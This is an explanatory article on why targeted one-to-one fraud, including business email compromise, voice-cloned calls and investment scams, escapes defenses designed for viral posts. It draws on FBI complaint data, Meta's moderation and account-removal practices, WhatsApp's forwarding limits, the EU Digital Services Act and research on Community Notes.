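# Why narrowly targeted deception escapes the defenses built for viral content

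## Deception aimed at a crowd and deception aimed at one person

Some online deception appears in public, in posts, videos and advertisements that anyone may come across. The rest reaches people privately, by email, text message, phone call or chat. Social media companies built their review teams and warning labels for the public kind, but criminals take a great deal of money by contacting people privately.

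Two invented cases show the difference. In the first, someone posts an old photograph of a queue outside a bank and claims that the bank ran out of cash this morning. By evening a million people have seen it. A few remember the photograph from years ago, others complain to the platform, and a reporter rings the bank. In the second, an accounts clerk at a building firm gets a call from what sounds like the managing director, asking the clerk to pay a supplier's invoice into the supplier's new account before five o'clock. The voice is a computer-generated copy, and the account belongs to a thief. Only the clerk hears the call, so no one else can question it.

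The photograph is an example of broadcast deception, which is false or misleading content placed where many people can see the same item. The call is an example of one-to-one deception, which reaches one person or a handful of people through a channel that others cannot see.

### The main kinds of one-to-one fraud

In phishing, an attacker poses as a trustworthy sender to get information or access from the recipient. Official definitions differ on whether the messages must go to many people. The definitions in the *phishing* entry of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's glossary are based on impersonation and trickery and don't specify the number of recipients. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Phishing* entry limits the word to "untargeted, mass emails". The broader sense is more useful because "mass phishing" can then refer to the untargeted kind.

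In spear-phishing, an attacker writes a fraudulent message for a particular person to obtain access, information or money. The attacker has to learn something about the target first, which takes time. According to Schneier on Security's *AI Will Increase the Quantity—and Quality—of Phishing Scams* (2024), attackers have therefore had to choose between a method that takes little work but seldom succeeds and one that takes more work but often does.

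Business email compromise, or BEC, is fraud in which someone poses as an executive, colleague or supplier to redirect a payment. According to the US Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) page *Business Email Compromise (BEC)*, criminals frequently break into a genuine business account and write from there, while others use a look-alike address. The fraud need not involve email. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which compiles complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), extends the definition to phone numbers and virtual meeting software, so the clerk's call would count as BEC.

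In one of the report's cases, from August 2025, people closing on a house wired more than $449,000 after receiving an email that appeared to come from their attorneys. Fraud of this sort depends on a pretext, an invented situation that makes the request seem reasonable. Here the criminal had little to make up, because the buyers did have attorneys and a purchase under way, and they were presumably expecting to send a large sum to somebody.

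Voice cloning generates speech that sounds like a particular person from recordings of that person, and criminals use it in several kinds of fraud. They can imitate an executive's voice to request a wire transfer, which makes the fraud business email compromise (BEC). They can also imitate a grandchild calling in tears to ask for money. The FBI classes that "distress" call as confidence and romance fraud, which covers any scheme in which the victim believes they have a relationship with the criminal, whether as family, friend or lover.

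Investment fraud, which uses false information to get people to invest, often begins in public and ends in private. In the cryptocurrency version, as the FBI describes it, criminals make contact through a text message, a social media site, an advertisement or a dating app, and quickly move the conversation to a messaging platform. There they introduce the victim to supposed insiders. The victim sends cryptocurrency to a fake trading platform, sees fake profits, and may be offered a loan to invest more. When the victim tries to withdraw the money, the criminals demand taxes and fees, then disappear. A moderator who removed the original advertisement would have caught the start of the scheme, but would not have seen the weeks of conversation in which the criminals did most of their persuading.

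### Audience and tailoring are separate

An item can be private without being personalized, or the reverse, but the two are easy to confuse because the most alarming frauds are both. Privacy here depends on how many people can see the item, and personalization on how far the sender has tailored it to what they know about the recipient. The examples below are invented.

| | Not tailored | Tailored |
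|---|---|---|
| **Many people can see the item** | The false post about the bank | A fake customer-service account answers one person's complaint in a public forum, mentioning that person's delayed flight |
| **One person or a few can see it** | A text about an unpaid road toll, which a criminal sends to 100,000 phones | The call to the accounts clerk in the managing director's voice |

The toll message and the forum reply are harder to classify. Each recipient of the toll message sees only their own copy, so no one can post a warning beneath it for the others. But 100,000 near-identical copies pass through a phone network, and the network's operator may be able to notice the repetition. The author of the forum reply wrote it for one traveler and may never use the wording again, but anyone who comes across it can point out that the airline's real account has a different name.

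Even mass messages vary more than the toll example suggests. *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million* (2026), a study of mobile messaging scams collected through Reddit, found that more than 95 percent of the scams in its data resembled one another in meaning but not in sentence structure. Rewording a toll notice is still far from tailoring it, since the notice contains nothing about its recipient, but rewording does make filters based on repeated text less useful.

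Tailoring also makes deception more effective when the channel stays the same. In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, an experiment with 7,700 participants, tailored emails had almost three times the click rate of generic ones. Both kinds arrived by email, so privacy cannot account for the difference.

### What Americans reported losing in 2025

IC3 received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025. Losses were $20.877 billion, 26 percent more than in 2024. The FBI attributes about 85 percent of those losses to fraud rather than to crimes such as intrusions and ransomware. The table shows the most relevant categories and the complaints that IC3 tagged as related to artificial intelligence.

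| Category | Complaints | Losses | AI-tagged complaints | AI-tagged losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All complaints | 1,008,597 | $20.88 billion | 22,364 | $893 million |
| Investment fraud | 72,984 | $8.65 billion | 4,356 | $632 million |
| Business email compromise | 24,768 | $3.05 billion | 135 | $30 million |
| Confidence and romance fraud | 23,159 | $929 million | 626 | $19 million |
| Phishing and spoofing | 191,561 | $216 million | 803 | $10 million |

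These categories don't separate public from private deception, so the report gives no total for one-to-one deception. The five costliest kinds of fraud give a rough idea of its scale. Investment fraud, BEC, fake technical support, romance fraud and impersonation of government officials together account for about $15.6 billion, three quarters of all reported losses. In most of these schemes, the victim deals directly with the criminal at some point, even if the first contact came through an advertisement.

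BEC produced about an eighth as many complaints as phishing and fourteen times the losses, or roughly $123,000 per complaint against $1,100. This difference doesn't measure the effect of tailoring, because businesses move larger sums than individuals do, and many people who report a phishing message have presumably lost nothing. IC3 also assigns each complaint a single crime type, so if a criminal gets a mailbox password through a phishing email and then uses the mailbox to redirect a payment, the whole loss may be counted under BEC.

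Complaints also miss many frauds, since people can't report a fraud they haven't discovered. Of the 3,780 victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud whom the FBI contacted in 2025, 78 percent did not know they were being defrauded. These were victims agents had managed to find, so the percentage may not hold for victims in general. Many others discover the fraud and tell no one. Fortune's *What a fool I was* (2026) compares $15.9 billion in reported scams, evidently from a different tally, with estimates of more than $500 billion a year.

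### What the AI tag can and cannot show

The AI-tagged complaints make up about 2 percent of all complaints and 4 percent of losses. In business email compromise (BEC), the category closest to the clerk's case, they make up only about 0.5 percent of complaints and 1 percent of losses. These low shares could mean that criminals rarely use AI for targeted fraud, or that victims don't notice when they do.

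The tag is an imprecise measure of AI's role in fraud because IC3 applies it when the information in a complaint refers to artificial intelligence. If a criminal used a chatbot to write a flawless email and the victim never suspected it, the complaint carries no tag. The security trade press has therefore treated the total as a minimum, and SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) calls it "a floor, not a ceiling". But the total can also include complaints where AI played no part in the deception. A victim may wrongly suspect AI, or may repeat a swindler's promise of returns from an "AI trading system" that never existed. The investment figures seem especially likely to include such complaints. The total is probably too low, but the definition does not guarantee it.

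Investment losses with a reported AI connection passed $632 million, while investment losses overall exceeded $8 billion. The FBI says this gap demonstrates that many victims do not realize how far AI may be involved. That may well be true, but the gap cannot demonstrate it, because it would be the same if criminals had used no AI in the remaining cases.

The FBI breaks down only about 13,500 of the AI-tagged complaints by crime type, with losses of about $799 million. The headline figures include roughly 8,900 more complaints and $95 million more in losses with no crime type, and the FBI does not explain why in the report. Some of these complaints could be BEC, but even if all $95 million belonged there, AI-tagged losses would be only about 4 percent of the BEC total.

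The low BEC number is better evidence about cloned voices than about written text. After a fraud like the one on the clerk, somebody asks the managing director about the call, and the director denies making it. The firm then knows that the voice was false, and a clone is an obvious explanation to put in the complaint. After an email fraud, the firm learns that a criminal wrote the message but not whether a chatbot helped. Specialists may not be able to tell from the text either. *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million* reports that its researchers could not distinguish human from machine writing in their scam messages. So 135 complaints out of 24,768 is very weak evidence about chatbots. It is only moderate evidence that voice cloning was uncommon in the BEC that victims reported in 2025, because some firms may have blamed a human mimic or left the detail out.

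The trend in losses gives some support to the view that this kind of fraud does not need AI. Reported BEC losses were $2.95 billion in 2023, $2.77 billion in 2024 and $3.05 billion in 2025, a rise of about 3 percent over two years in which AI writing tools became commonplace. Investment fraud losses rose by 89 percent over the same period. This evidence is not conclusive, because better filters and bank checks could have hidden an increase in BEC attempts. Still, a criminal inside a supplier's real mailbox can read the real invoices and copy the supplier's style, so a language model would mainly save typing. AI probably helps more in scams that require weeks of talking to strangers. The FBI describes investment scammers using it to generate thousands of conversations that look different to each prospective victim.

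One-to-one deception is hard for defenders to catch with or without AI. The clerk would face much the same problem if the caller were a skilled human impressionist. AI may change how many clerks receive such a call and how well the caller has prepared.

### The missing inputs

A platform dealing with the photograph of the bank queue can count views, read complaints from people who saw the post, and compare the image with earlier copies. It can also give fact-checkers time to ring the bank, then label the post for everyone who comes across it afterward. The call to the clerk has one listener, lasts a few minutes and leaves no public copy to label. Defenders lose some of these inputs because the channel is private, and others because the message is tailored and so resembles nothing they have seen before. Mass phishing is private but repetitive, so they lose the first group and keep much of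 the second. They keep much of the first group and lose the second with the tailored forum reply, which is public but written for one person. Which inputs do defenses against viral content need, and which are missing when the audience is one person?

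## How platforms find deceptive posts

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram, Messenger and WhatsApp, has described its moderation in enough detail for an outsider to trace how it handles a public post. Suppose someone has just posted the old photograph of the bank queue on Facebook.

### Screening and user reports

Platforms first check posts with software. Meta credits automated checks with removing most rule-breaking content before any user complains. *Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media* (Augenstein, Bakker and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar first step at X and TikTok. A classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, estimates how much harm a new post could do. The platform then blocks the worst material, such as depictions of child sexual exploitation, before it appears.

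This step doesn't require anyone to have seen the post, because the software can work from the post alone. But it probably wouldn't flag the bank photograph, because the picture is genuine, the caption is an ordinary sentence about a bank, and nothing in the post shows how old the photograph is.

The software still depends indirectly on earlier audiences, because Meta trains it on the decisions of human reviewers, who spend much of their time on posts that users reported or that were spreading fast. If a kind of fraud seldom reaches reviewers, Meta presumably has few examples of it to train the software on.

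Meta also makes mistakes when it enforces its rules. In its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), the company puts its precision for the first half of 2026, meaning the share of enforcement actions that were correct, at about 91 percent on Facebook and 92 percent on Instagram.

The next input, user reports, does depend on an audience, because at least one person has to see the post, suspect it and bother to report it. If a million people see the bank post, there is a good chance that one of them will remember the photograph. Facebook's *How We Review Content* (2020) explains that when many people report the same thing, software can apply one decision to all the identical reports so that reviewers don't repeat the work.

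Even deceptive posts that reach a large audience may draw few useful reports from users. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes two such frauds. In one, criminals posted AI-generated images in Facebook groups to find people who would respond, then told them they had won a prize and had to pay to release it. Users often took the original posts for ordinary junk. In the other, fake animal-rescue charities collected donations on Instagram. Because donors expect nothing in return, many never learned that they had been defrauded.

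### Who gets reviewed first

Reviewers can't look at everything, so the order of the queue matters. Facebook once worked through reports largely by date, but by 2018 it was comparing its method to emergency room triage. *Hard Questions* (2018) explains that hate speech seen a million times in ten minutes is far worse than hate speech seen ten times in thirty minutes. Meta now ranks posts by severity, virality (how quickly people are sharing them), and how likely they are to break a rule.

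According to Meta's *How technology helps prioritize review*, the company also prioritizes viral content with the potential to reach a large audience. Meta has used estimates of a post's future views to rank a separate queue, in which staff recheck decisions that may have been mistaken. A post can therefore move up before many people have seen it, but only if Meta expects that many will.

Meta names the ranking factors without giving their weights, but an invented formula can show how much reach could matter. The formula multiplies an item's expected views by the chance that it breaks a rule and by the harm done per view. With a million expected views, a 30 percent chance of breaking a rule and one unit of harm per view, the bank post would score 300,000. A fraudulent message to one person would score 900, even with a 90 percent chance of breaking a rule and a thousand times as much harm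 to its reader.

Ranking posts by reach is one way to allocate scarce staff, and a different formula could reverse the order. Meta gives priority to some severe cases, such as posts related to suicide. A platform could do the same for a message that threatens someone's savings, but it would first have to know that the message existed.

When a post reaches the front of the queue, the reviewer needs the post, some context and often knowledge of the local language, however many people have seen it. The reviewer's decision is more useful when many people have yet to see the post. If a misleading photograph is spreading, a decision made in the evening can still protect everyone who would have seen it the next morning. If a fraudulent call has already persuaded a clerk to send a payment, a correct decision about the call protects no one else from it.

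### Labels, reduced distribution and Meta's policy on fraud

A platform that decides to act against a post can remove it, show it to fewer people or attach a warning. Reduced distribution and warnings protect people who have not yet seen the post, so they don't help when the only recipient has already read it.

To identify posts like the bank photograph, Meta used to rely on independent fact-checkers. When they rated a post false, Facebook stopped promoting it. In January 2025 Meta announced that it would replace this program, starting in the United States, with Community Notes, in which users write and rate corrections. Augenstein and colleagues point out that Meta does not currently reduce the distribution of posts with notes.

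The same announcement made an exception to this retreat for fraud. Meta said its software would keep looking for serious violations, including fraud and scams, terrorism, child sexual exploitation and drugs. For less serious violations, it would generally wait for a user report. Meta still has a standard against fraud, scams and deceptive practices, and it continued to remove accounts under its fraud rules in 2026. Under these rules, Meta should remove a fake investment advertisement, but the bank rumor would probably get a note at most if it asks nobody for money.

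Meta says it removed more than 159 million scam advertisements in 2025, 92 percent of them before anyone reported them (*Integrity Reports, H1 2026*, 2026). This figure covers only advertisements Meta eventually removed, so it can't show how many others ran undetected. Meta calls its published fraud data a beginning and promises more.

### Finding the copies

After a reviewer has judged one copy of the photograph, software can look for the rest. Platforms use perceptual hashes, short codes that stay nearly the same when an image changes slightly, because an exact comparison of files would fail as soon as someone cropped or compressed the picture. Meta's PDQ system, for example, gives each image a code of 256 bits. The codes of unrelated pictures differ in about half of those bits, while two codes that differ in 31 or fewer usually come from the same picture.

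Copy matching requires a first copy that someone has already judged and later items that resemble it. It can work even if few people see each copy. If a criminal sends the same fake toll notice to 100,000 phones, identifying one copy could in principle expose the others, provided a company can examine them. Rewording makes matching harder, and a call scripted around one clerk's employer, supplier and invoice may have no close copy.

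### Prevalence

Meta's main measure of how well all this works is prevalence, which it publishes for several kinds of harmful content:

**Prevalence = views of rule-breaking content ÷ views of all content**

Facebook estimates the prevalence of rule-breaking content by taking a random sample of views and having the content labeled. A post seen a million times is a million times more likely to enter the sample than a post seen once (Facebook, 2019). The company compared this to testing air for pollution, where the concentration matters. One person can also account for many views. In Meta's guide to its *Widely Viewed Content Report*, a person who looks at the same post every morning for a week adds seven views but only one viewer.

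Prevalence has an advantage over counts of complaints or removals because its sample can include posts that nobody reported and that the software missed. A platform therefore can't improve the figure simply by overlooking deceptive posts. Prevalence is a sensible measure for public posts that do a little harm to each of many viewers.

Sampling views is a poor way to measure frauds that each reach one person. Suppose Facebook had 100 billion views in a quarter, a round number that is surely too low, and criminals showed 10,000 different frauds once each, to one person apiece, in places where Meta could sample them. If Meta sampled 100,000 views at random, it would have about a 1% chance of finding even one of the frauds.

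| | Views | Share of all views | Expected number in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bank post | 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 1 |
| 10,000 frauds, each seen once | 10,000 | 0.00001% | 0.01 |
| A change of one hundredth of a percentage point | 10,000,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

The sample would have about a 1 percent chance of including any of the 10,000 frauds. Meta publishes prevalence to the nearest hundredth of a percent, so around ten million such frauds would be needed to move the published figure by one step. The bank post wouldn't move it alone either, but ten posts of that size would. The prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook rose by about 0.05 percentage points between late 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, which Meta attributed to events in the world. On the invented total, that rise would equal 50 million views.

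Prevalence counts a view of a fraudulent invoice the same as a view of a misleading photograph, even though the frauds could cause large losses. If one in a hundred of 10,000 frauds succeeded and each success cost $123,000, the average loss in the FBI's 2025 complaints about business email compromise, the victims would lose $12.3 million.

### What encryption hides

Most of these steps require the company to read the content, which end-to-end encryption prevents on WhatsApp. The sender's phone scrambles each message so that only the devices in the conversation can unscramble it. WhatsApp's servers pass along only the scrambled version, so the company can't run a classifier on its servers to check the text, send the message to a reviewer or sample private messages to calculate prevalence.

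Even when a messaging company can't read messages, it can see an account's phone number, when the account registered and how it connects to the service. It can also see which accounts are in contact and how often, along with details such as profile pictures. A new account that writes to hundreds of strangers in an hour therefore looks suspicious.

The recipient of a message can also choose to reveal it. When a WhatsApp user reports a contact, the app sends the company the last few messages from that contact. ThaiCERT's *Meta and 11 Countries Dismantle Southeast Asian Scam Network* (2026) describes a related Messenger feature that can ask users to share recent messages so that AI can check them for signs of a scam. Because of encryption, the company can't read the messages unless the recipient decides to share them, and a clerk who believes the managing director is calling has no reason to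 report anything.

### Counting forwards

WhatsApp applies an idea from public moderation to encrypted chat by slowing messages that spread. When a user forwards a message, the app marks the new copy as forwarded and adds one to a counter that travels with it. A user can normally forward a message to up to five chats at a time. After a chain of five forwards, the app marks the message as forwarded many times, and users can then pass it on to only one chat at a time. The counter is inside the encrypted message, so the apps can enforce the rule without WhatsApp learning what the message contains.

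WhatsApp's one-chat limit on forwarding highly forwarded messages works against exponential growth. If every recipient forwarded a rumor to five new chats, the fifth round alone would reach 3,125 chats. If each recipient could then forward it to only one chat at a time, the rumor would stop multiplying unless people forwarded it repeatedly. After WhatsApp introduced the limit in April 2020, it reported a 70 percent fall in the number of highly forwarded messages. This is good evidence that the limit reduced forwarding, though some people may have copied and pasted the text instead, which creates a new message with a forward count of zero.

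An original message to one person starts with a forwarding count of zero and normally stays there. If a criminal writes separately to 10,000 people, each message has a count of zero, even if the wording is identical, because the counter measures how far one message has traveled from its first sender. The count would rise if a victim forwarded the message to a friend or a fact-checking tipline, but a victim who does that has probably already begun to doubt it.

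### The line in European law

The European Union's Digital Services Act makes a similar distinction based on audience. It defines an online platform as a service that stores information for its users and disseminates it to the public, which means making it available to a potentially unlimited number of people. The largest platforms must assess the risks their services create and take steps to reduce them.

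Recital 14, in the Act's explanatory introduction, excludes email and private messaging from the definition of an online platform because people use them to communicate with "a finite number of persons determined by the sender". It allows the platform rules to apply to public groups and open channels. A messaging company can still have lighter duties as an intermediary, but the platform rules don't apply to its private conversations.

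In January 2026 the European Commission designated WhatsApp a very large online platform under the Digital Services Act, a category for platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. It did so because of Channels, a feature that lets organizations and individuals post to an unlimited number of followers. The designation does not cover private messages and calls. Meta would have to consider the kind of risk created by a criminal posting the bank photograph on a channel, but the platform rules would not apply if the criminal called the clerk through the same app.

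The Act distinguishes public messages from private ones, regardless of whether they are tailored to the recipient. It covers the fake airline reply, which the criminal wrote for one traveler but posted in a public forum, and leaves out the toll notice sent privately to 100,000 phones. There is a good reason to exclude private messages, since looking for deception in them would require companies to inspect everybody's conversations. But the exclusion means that the Act's strongest duties don't apply where much of the one-to-one fraud takes place.

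### Removing accounts instead of posts

Platforms can also stop fraud without waiting for a post to spread, by looking for suspicious accounts and behavior. This is the best reason to think they may be able to stop private deception.

In early 2026, Meta disabled more than 575,000 Facebook accounts that had posted little or nothing. Most were created in Pakistan, and the company believes someone was storing them for later use in scams. The accounts had almost no content to classify, but a program seemed to have assembled their names from Hindi characters, in combinations a Hindi speaker would be very unlikely to use. Registration information also set the accounts apart. In the gift-card fraud that began with AI-generated images, a small number of devices controlled a disproportionate share of more than 500,000 accounts and pages.

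Links can be useful in the same way. Criminals registered web addresses that resembled those of well-known convenience stores and sent them in private messages to buyers and sellers in Taiwan. Meta compared new registrations with the stores' names, so it didn't have to wait for a victim to complain about a message. It blocked more than 10,000 addresses, some before anyone had used them on its services.

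WhatsApp relies heavily on this approach. It banned more than 6.8 million accounts linked to scam centers in the first half of 2025, including accounts the centers had not yet used, according to Meta's *New WhatsApp Tools and Tips to Beat Messaging Scams* (2025). Scam centers are criminal businesses, often staffed by people held there by force, that run many frauds at once. Meta's *Fighting Scammers and Protecting People With New Technology and Partnerships* (2026) reports that the company removed 10.9 million accounts from Facebook and Instagram in 2025.

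The WhatsApp figures for 2026 each cover a particular country and problem. NDTV's *WhatsApp Banned 9,400-Plus Accounts In 12 Weeks Over Digital Arrest Fraud* covers a campaign in India between January and March. In a "digital arrest", a criminal posing as a police officer or other official tells victims they are under investigation and pressures them to pay. In November, Dunya News' *Meta shuts down 176,000 WhatsApp accounts on PTA's request* (2026) reported a much larger removal in Pakistan, aimed at accounts on deactivated or recycled phone numbers.

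| Period | Service | Accounts removed | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to June 2025 | WhatsApp | More than 6.8 million | Accounts linked to scam centers |
| All of 2025 | Facebook and Instagram | 10.9 million | Accounts linked to scam centers |
| January to March 2026 | WhatsApp in India | More than 9,400 | "Digital arrest" scams |
| Reported November 2026 | WhatsApp in Pakistan | 176,000 | Deactivated or recycled numbers |

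These figures measure different things, so they can't be used to tell whether WhatsApp removed more scam accounts in 2026 than in 2025. The Indian case is more useful as an example of how WhatsApp finds such accounts. According to News Arena India, WhatsApp started from a few suspicious signs, mapped the accounts connected to them and then acted against the whole network. It also began looking for police and government logos in profile pictures, which it can examine without reading any messages.

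In all these cases the criminals reuse devices, register accounts in batches and borrow the same official logos. A scam center could write a different message to every victim and still leave those traces. Account enforcement may therefore help most against large operations, such as those running cryptocurrency investment schemes. Because investment fraud is so costly, this is a substantial exception to the rule that a deceptive post must reach an audience before platforms can detect it.

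It is hard to tell how much fraud account removals prevent, because the number of removed accounts can rise when a company gets better at finding them or when criminals create more. Criminals can also easily replace removed accounts. An international operation against West African scam networks in October 2026 removed more than 3.7 million social media accounts but led to 28 arrests, according to IANS's *US-led scam crackdown removes 3.7 million social media accounts* (2026). Meta expects disruption to move criminals elsewhere more often than it stops them.

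Criminals also spread each fraud across several companies. WhatsApp, Meta and OpenAI together disrupted a scheme from Cambodia in which the criminals moved victims from a text message to WhatsApp and then to Telegram before asking for cryptocurrency. WhatsApp acknowledges in Bar and Bench's *WhatsApp banned 9,400 accounts used for digital arrest scams in 2026* that it can disrupt accounts and networks, but that the payments and much of the criminal organization are outside WhatsApp.

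Account enforcement is weakest against a criminal who needs only one account and steals an established one. A supplier's hijacked mailbox, for example, may contain ten years of honest correspondence. The criminal can use it to send one message to a customer who already expects an invoice, without having to register anything, contact strangers or copy a logo.

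## How crowds correct false posts

Meta's software would probably let the photograph of the bank queue through, but a user who saw the same picture years ago could spot the problem at once. Community Notes lets such users attach a correction to the post. X, formerly Twitter, began the system as a small trial in 2021. Meta's *Community Notes* page describes the company's version on Facebook, Instagram and Threads.

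### From a proposed note to a visible one

On X, volunteers called contributors write and rate the notes. New contributors can only rate notes until they have built up a record. Suppose a contributor who can write notes sees the bank post and proposes one explaining that the photograph dates from 2019, with a link to the newspaper that first printed it. At first, only other contributors can see the note. They mark it helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, and X's software uses their ratings to determine whether to show it to everyone else.

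According to X, a note needs agreement between contributors who have sometimes disagreed in their past ratings. If the software only counted votes, a large or well-organized faction could publish or bury whatever it liked. Mohammadi et al. (2026) explain that the software places contributors along a spectrum of opinion based on how they rated earlier notes, so nobody has to label them as left or right.

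Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, describe the scoring model, which predicts the rating that a given person will give a given note:

**Predicted rating = overall mean + rater intercept + note intercept + (rater factor × note factor)**

A rating of helpful counts as 1, somewhat helpful as 0.5 and not helpful as 0. The overall mean is a baseline for all ratings. The rater intercept is high for someone who marks nearly everything helpful, so that person's approval is weak evidence about any one note. The rater factor and note factor are positions on the spectrum of opinion. If they have the same sign, their product is positive and raises the predicted rating. If their signs differ, the product is negative and lowers it. The note intercept measures the approval that remains after accounting for the raters' habits and opinions, and X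 uses it as the note's helpfulness score.

X's program searches for the values that bring its predictions closest to the real ratings. It also penalizes large values, and penalizes intercepts more heavily than factors, so if shared opinion can explain why people liked a note, the model tends to attribute the ratings to that before raising the note's intercept. Under X's published rules, a note generally needs an intercept of at least 0.40 to appear under the post, though some cases have extra conditions.

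An invented example with four raters shows how this differs from a majority vote. Ann, Bashir and Carla usually agree with one another, and Dev usually disagrees with them. The overall mean is 0.5 and all four rater intercepts are zero. One proposed note gives the date of the photograph, and another blames the government's banking policy for the panic.

| | Rater factor | Note giving the date | Note blaming the government |
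|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | +1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bashir | +1 | 1 | 1 |
| Carla | +1 | 1 | 1 |
| Dev | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Average rating** | | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| **Note factor** | | 0 | 0.5 |
| **Note intercept** | | 0.5 | 0 |

An intercept of 0.5 and a factor of zero reproduce all four ratings of the note about the date, since 0.5 + 0 + 0.5 + 0 = 1. The intercept is above 0.40, so the note appears. Three of the four raters also liked the note about the government, but a factor of 0.5 and an intercept of zero explain their ratings. The prediction is 0.5 + 0 + 0 + (1 × 0.5) = 1 for Ann and 0.5 + 0 + 0 + (−1 × 0.5) = 0 for Dev. Because its intercept is below 0.40, this note stays hidden. The example leaves out the penalties, which pull scores toward zero, and X requires more than four ratings before it publishes a note.

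Outsiders can check this because X publishes the code and the ratings. In *Request a Note*, Chuai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the algorithm and matched X's decision on 99.7 percent of notes. But the algorithm measures agreement rather than accuracy. Goyal and colleagues point out that, after adjusting for raters' opinions, it gives every rater equal influence, so a contributor who read the sources has no more influence than one who glanced at the note.

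### Asking for a note

Contributors can't look at every post, so since mid-2024 X has let other users request a note. According to *Request a Note*, X's guide from the trial period, any account with a verified phone number can initially make up to five requests a day. Under the same guide's rules, X alerts its Top Writers, contributors whose earlier notes others found helpful, when a post has five requests or one for every 25,000 views, whichever is larger. With a million views, the bank post would need 40 requests.

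X has since adjusted the rule. *Supply vs. Demand in Community-Based Fact-Checking on Social Media* (Pilarski and Pröllochs, 2026) gives a minimum of four requests for the period it studied, with the same rate of requests per view. A message that only one person can see will never reach either minimum.

Most public posts don't reach five requests either. The request data that Chuai and colleagues downloaded in May 2025 covered 2.4 million posts, of which 6.3 percent had at least five requests. They analyzed 98,685 English posts from that group and found that 53.6 percent had at least one proposed note, but contributors would have written most of those notes without the requests. They estimate that requests prompted notes on about 12 percent of posts, but the paper is inconsistent about whether that means 12 percent of all the requested posts or of only those with notes. Requests therefore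 produced a note for between 6 and 12 percent of the posts analyzed.

People also tend to request notes on posts that already have large audiences. Pilarski and Pröllochs compared 558,190 notes with an equal number of requests and found that the requested posts averaged 4.8 million views, against 2.2 million for the posts contributors chose to annotate. To test whether the alerts work, they compared Top Writers, who can see the alerts, with other contributors writing about the same post at the same time. On average, an alert raised the rate at which Top Writers wrote notes by 32 percent. The effect was strongest for alerts that first appeared 12 to 24 hours after posting. It was too small to distinguish from chance for alerts that appeared in the first six hours, when a correction could protect the most people.

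### What a visible note does

Slaughter and colleagues (2025) examined what happens after a note appears on a post. They followed 40,078 posts from 2023 on which contributors had proposed notes. They compared each post that received a visible note with a weighted combination of posts that didn't, chosen to match its course until the note appeared. The difference between the two after that point is an estimate of the note's effect.

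*The Laziness of the Crowd* (Wack, Warren and Alam, 2026) summarizes the results. In the 48 hours after a note appeared, reposts fell by about 46 percent and likes by 44 percent. Notes that appeared within 12 hours of the post cut later reposts by about half, while those that appeared after 47 hours had hardly any effect. Slaughter and colleagues also found that posts with notes spread through shorter chains of reposters.

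These percentages apply only to reposts made after the note appears. Suppose the bank post would have collected 1,000 reposts without a note. If the note appears after the first 250, a 46 percent cut in the remaining 750 prevents 345 reposts. If it appears after 750, the same cut prevents only 115. The real posts were closer to the second case, since notes reduced their total reposts by a little under 12 percent.

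Studies of Community Notes as a whole have produced mixed results. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (Borenstein, Warren and colleagues, 2025) cites two analyses by the same team. One found that notes reduced the spread of misleading posts by 61 percent on average, and the other found no effect on engagement with misinformation. They could both be right if notes reduce the spread of the posts that get them, but most misleading posts get a note too late or not at all.

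People whose false posts receive a visible note don't seem to post fewer falsehoods afterward. Chuai, Renault and colleagues (2026), in *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users*, followed 19,854 accounts for four weeks before and after a correction. They compared accounts whose posts received visible notes with similar accounts whose notes stayed hidden. Overall, they found no detectable change in how much people posted or in how many misleading posts they wrote. The quarter of accounts with the most misleading earlier posts posted 10.2 percent more after their first correction. The evidence that they also posted more misleading material was weaker and relied on a language model to classify posts as misleading.

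A note on a fake investment advertisement could therefore warn later readers. But there is little reason to expect it to discourage the criminal, who can post another advertisement or keep deceiving the people who have already replied.

### Notes that come late or never appear

Most notes never become visible. Borenstein and colleagues counted 1.5 million notes written between January 2021 and January 2025. Contributors rated 135,000 of them (about 9 percent) helpful and 51,000 unhelpful. The other 1.3 million had too few ratings for a verdict. Social Media Lab's *About the NoteTracker Dashboard* puts the visible share at 10.9 percent.

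Some of those notes are rightly hidden because they are wrong, repeat another note or defend a post that needs no correction, but good notes are hidden too. Wack and colleagues cite an analysis by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, which found that X never showed users 74 percent of the accurate notes about the 2024 US presidential election. They also cite simulations in which the algorithm withheld more than 40 percent of helpful notes, and coordinated raters making up 5 to 20 percent of the total could suppress notes on subjects they chose.

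Notes that do appear often arrive after much of the audience has moved on. Borenstein and colleagues cite an average wait of 15.5 hours for raters to reach enough agreement, while Wack and colleagues cite 26 hours. X began testing a new way of scoring notes in November 2025 after criticism of these delays, according to a public comment published by the Oversight Board (2025), which reviews Meta's moderation decisions. X has also built a way for AI programs to propose notes. That could help with posts for which nobody has written a note, but it wouldn't by itself supply the missing ratings.

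Wack and colleagues found that notes appeared less often on claims that were hard to check because those notes received fewer ratings. They collected 2,250 posts about vaccines on which contributors had proposed notes, and asked 382 people how believable the claims were and how hard they would be to check. Notes appeared on 9.3 percent of the claims judged easiest to check and 5.0 percent of those judged hardest. Contributors wrote just as many notes about the hard claims, but the best note on a post received nearly 25 fewer ratings for the hardest claims than for the easiest. The number of "not helpful" ratings did not change significantly, so raters seem to have skipped notes on the hard claims rather than objected to them.

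Vaccine posts that were both believable and hard to check were the least likely to have visible notes, with only 4.6 percent having one. Only two people judged each post, and they agreed weakly about how hard it was to check. That kind of noise usually hides a pattern rather than creating one, so the pattern is probably real for vaccine claims. If the same is true of fraud, crowds will be least useful against a well-made pretext, because a criminal designs it to be believable and hard to check.

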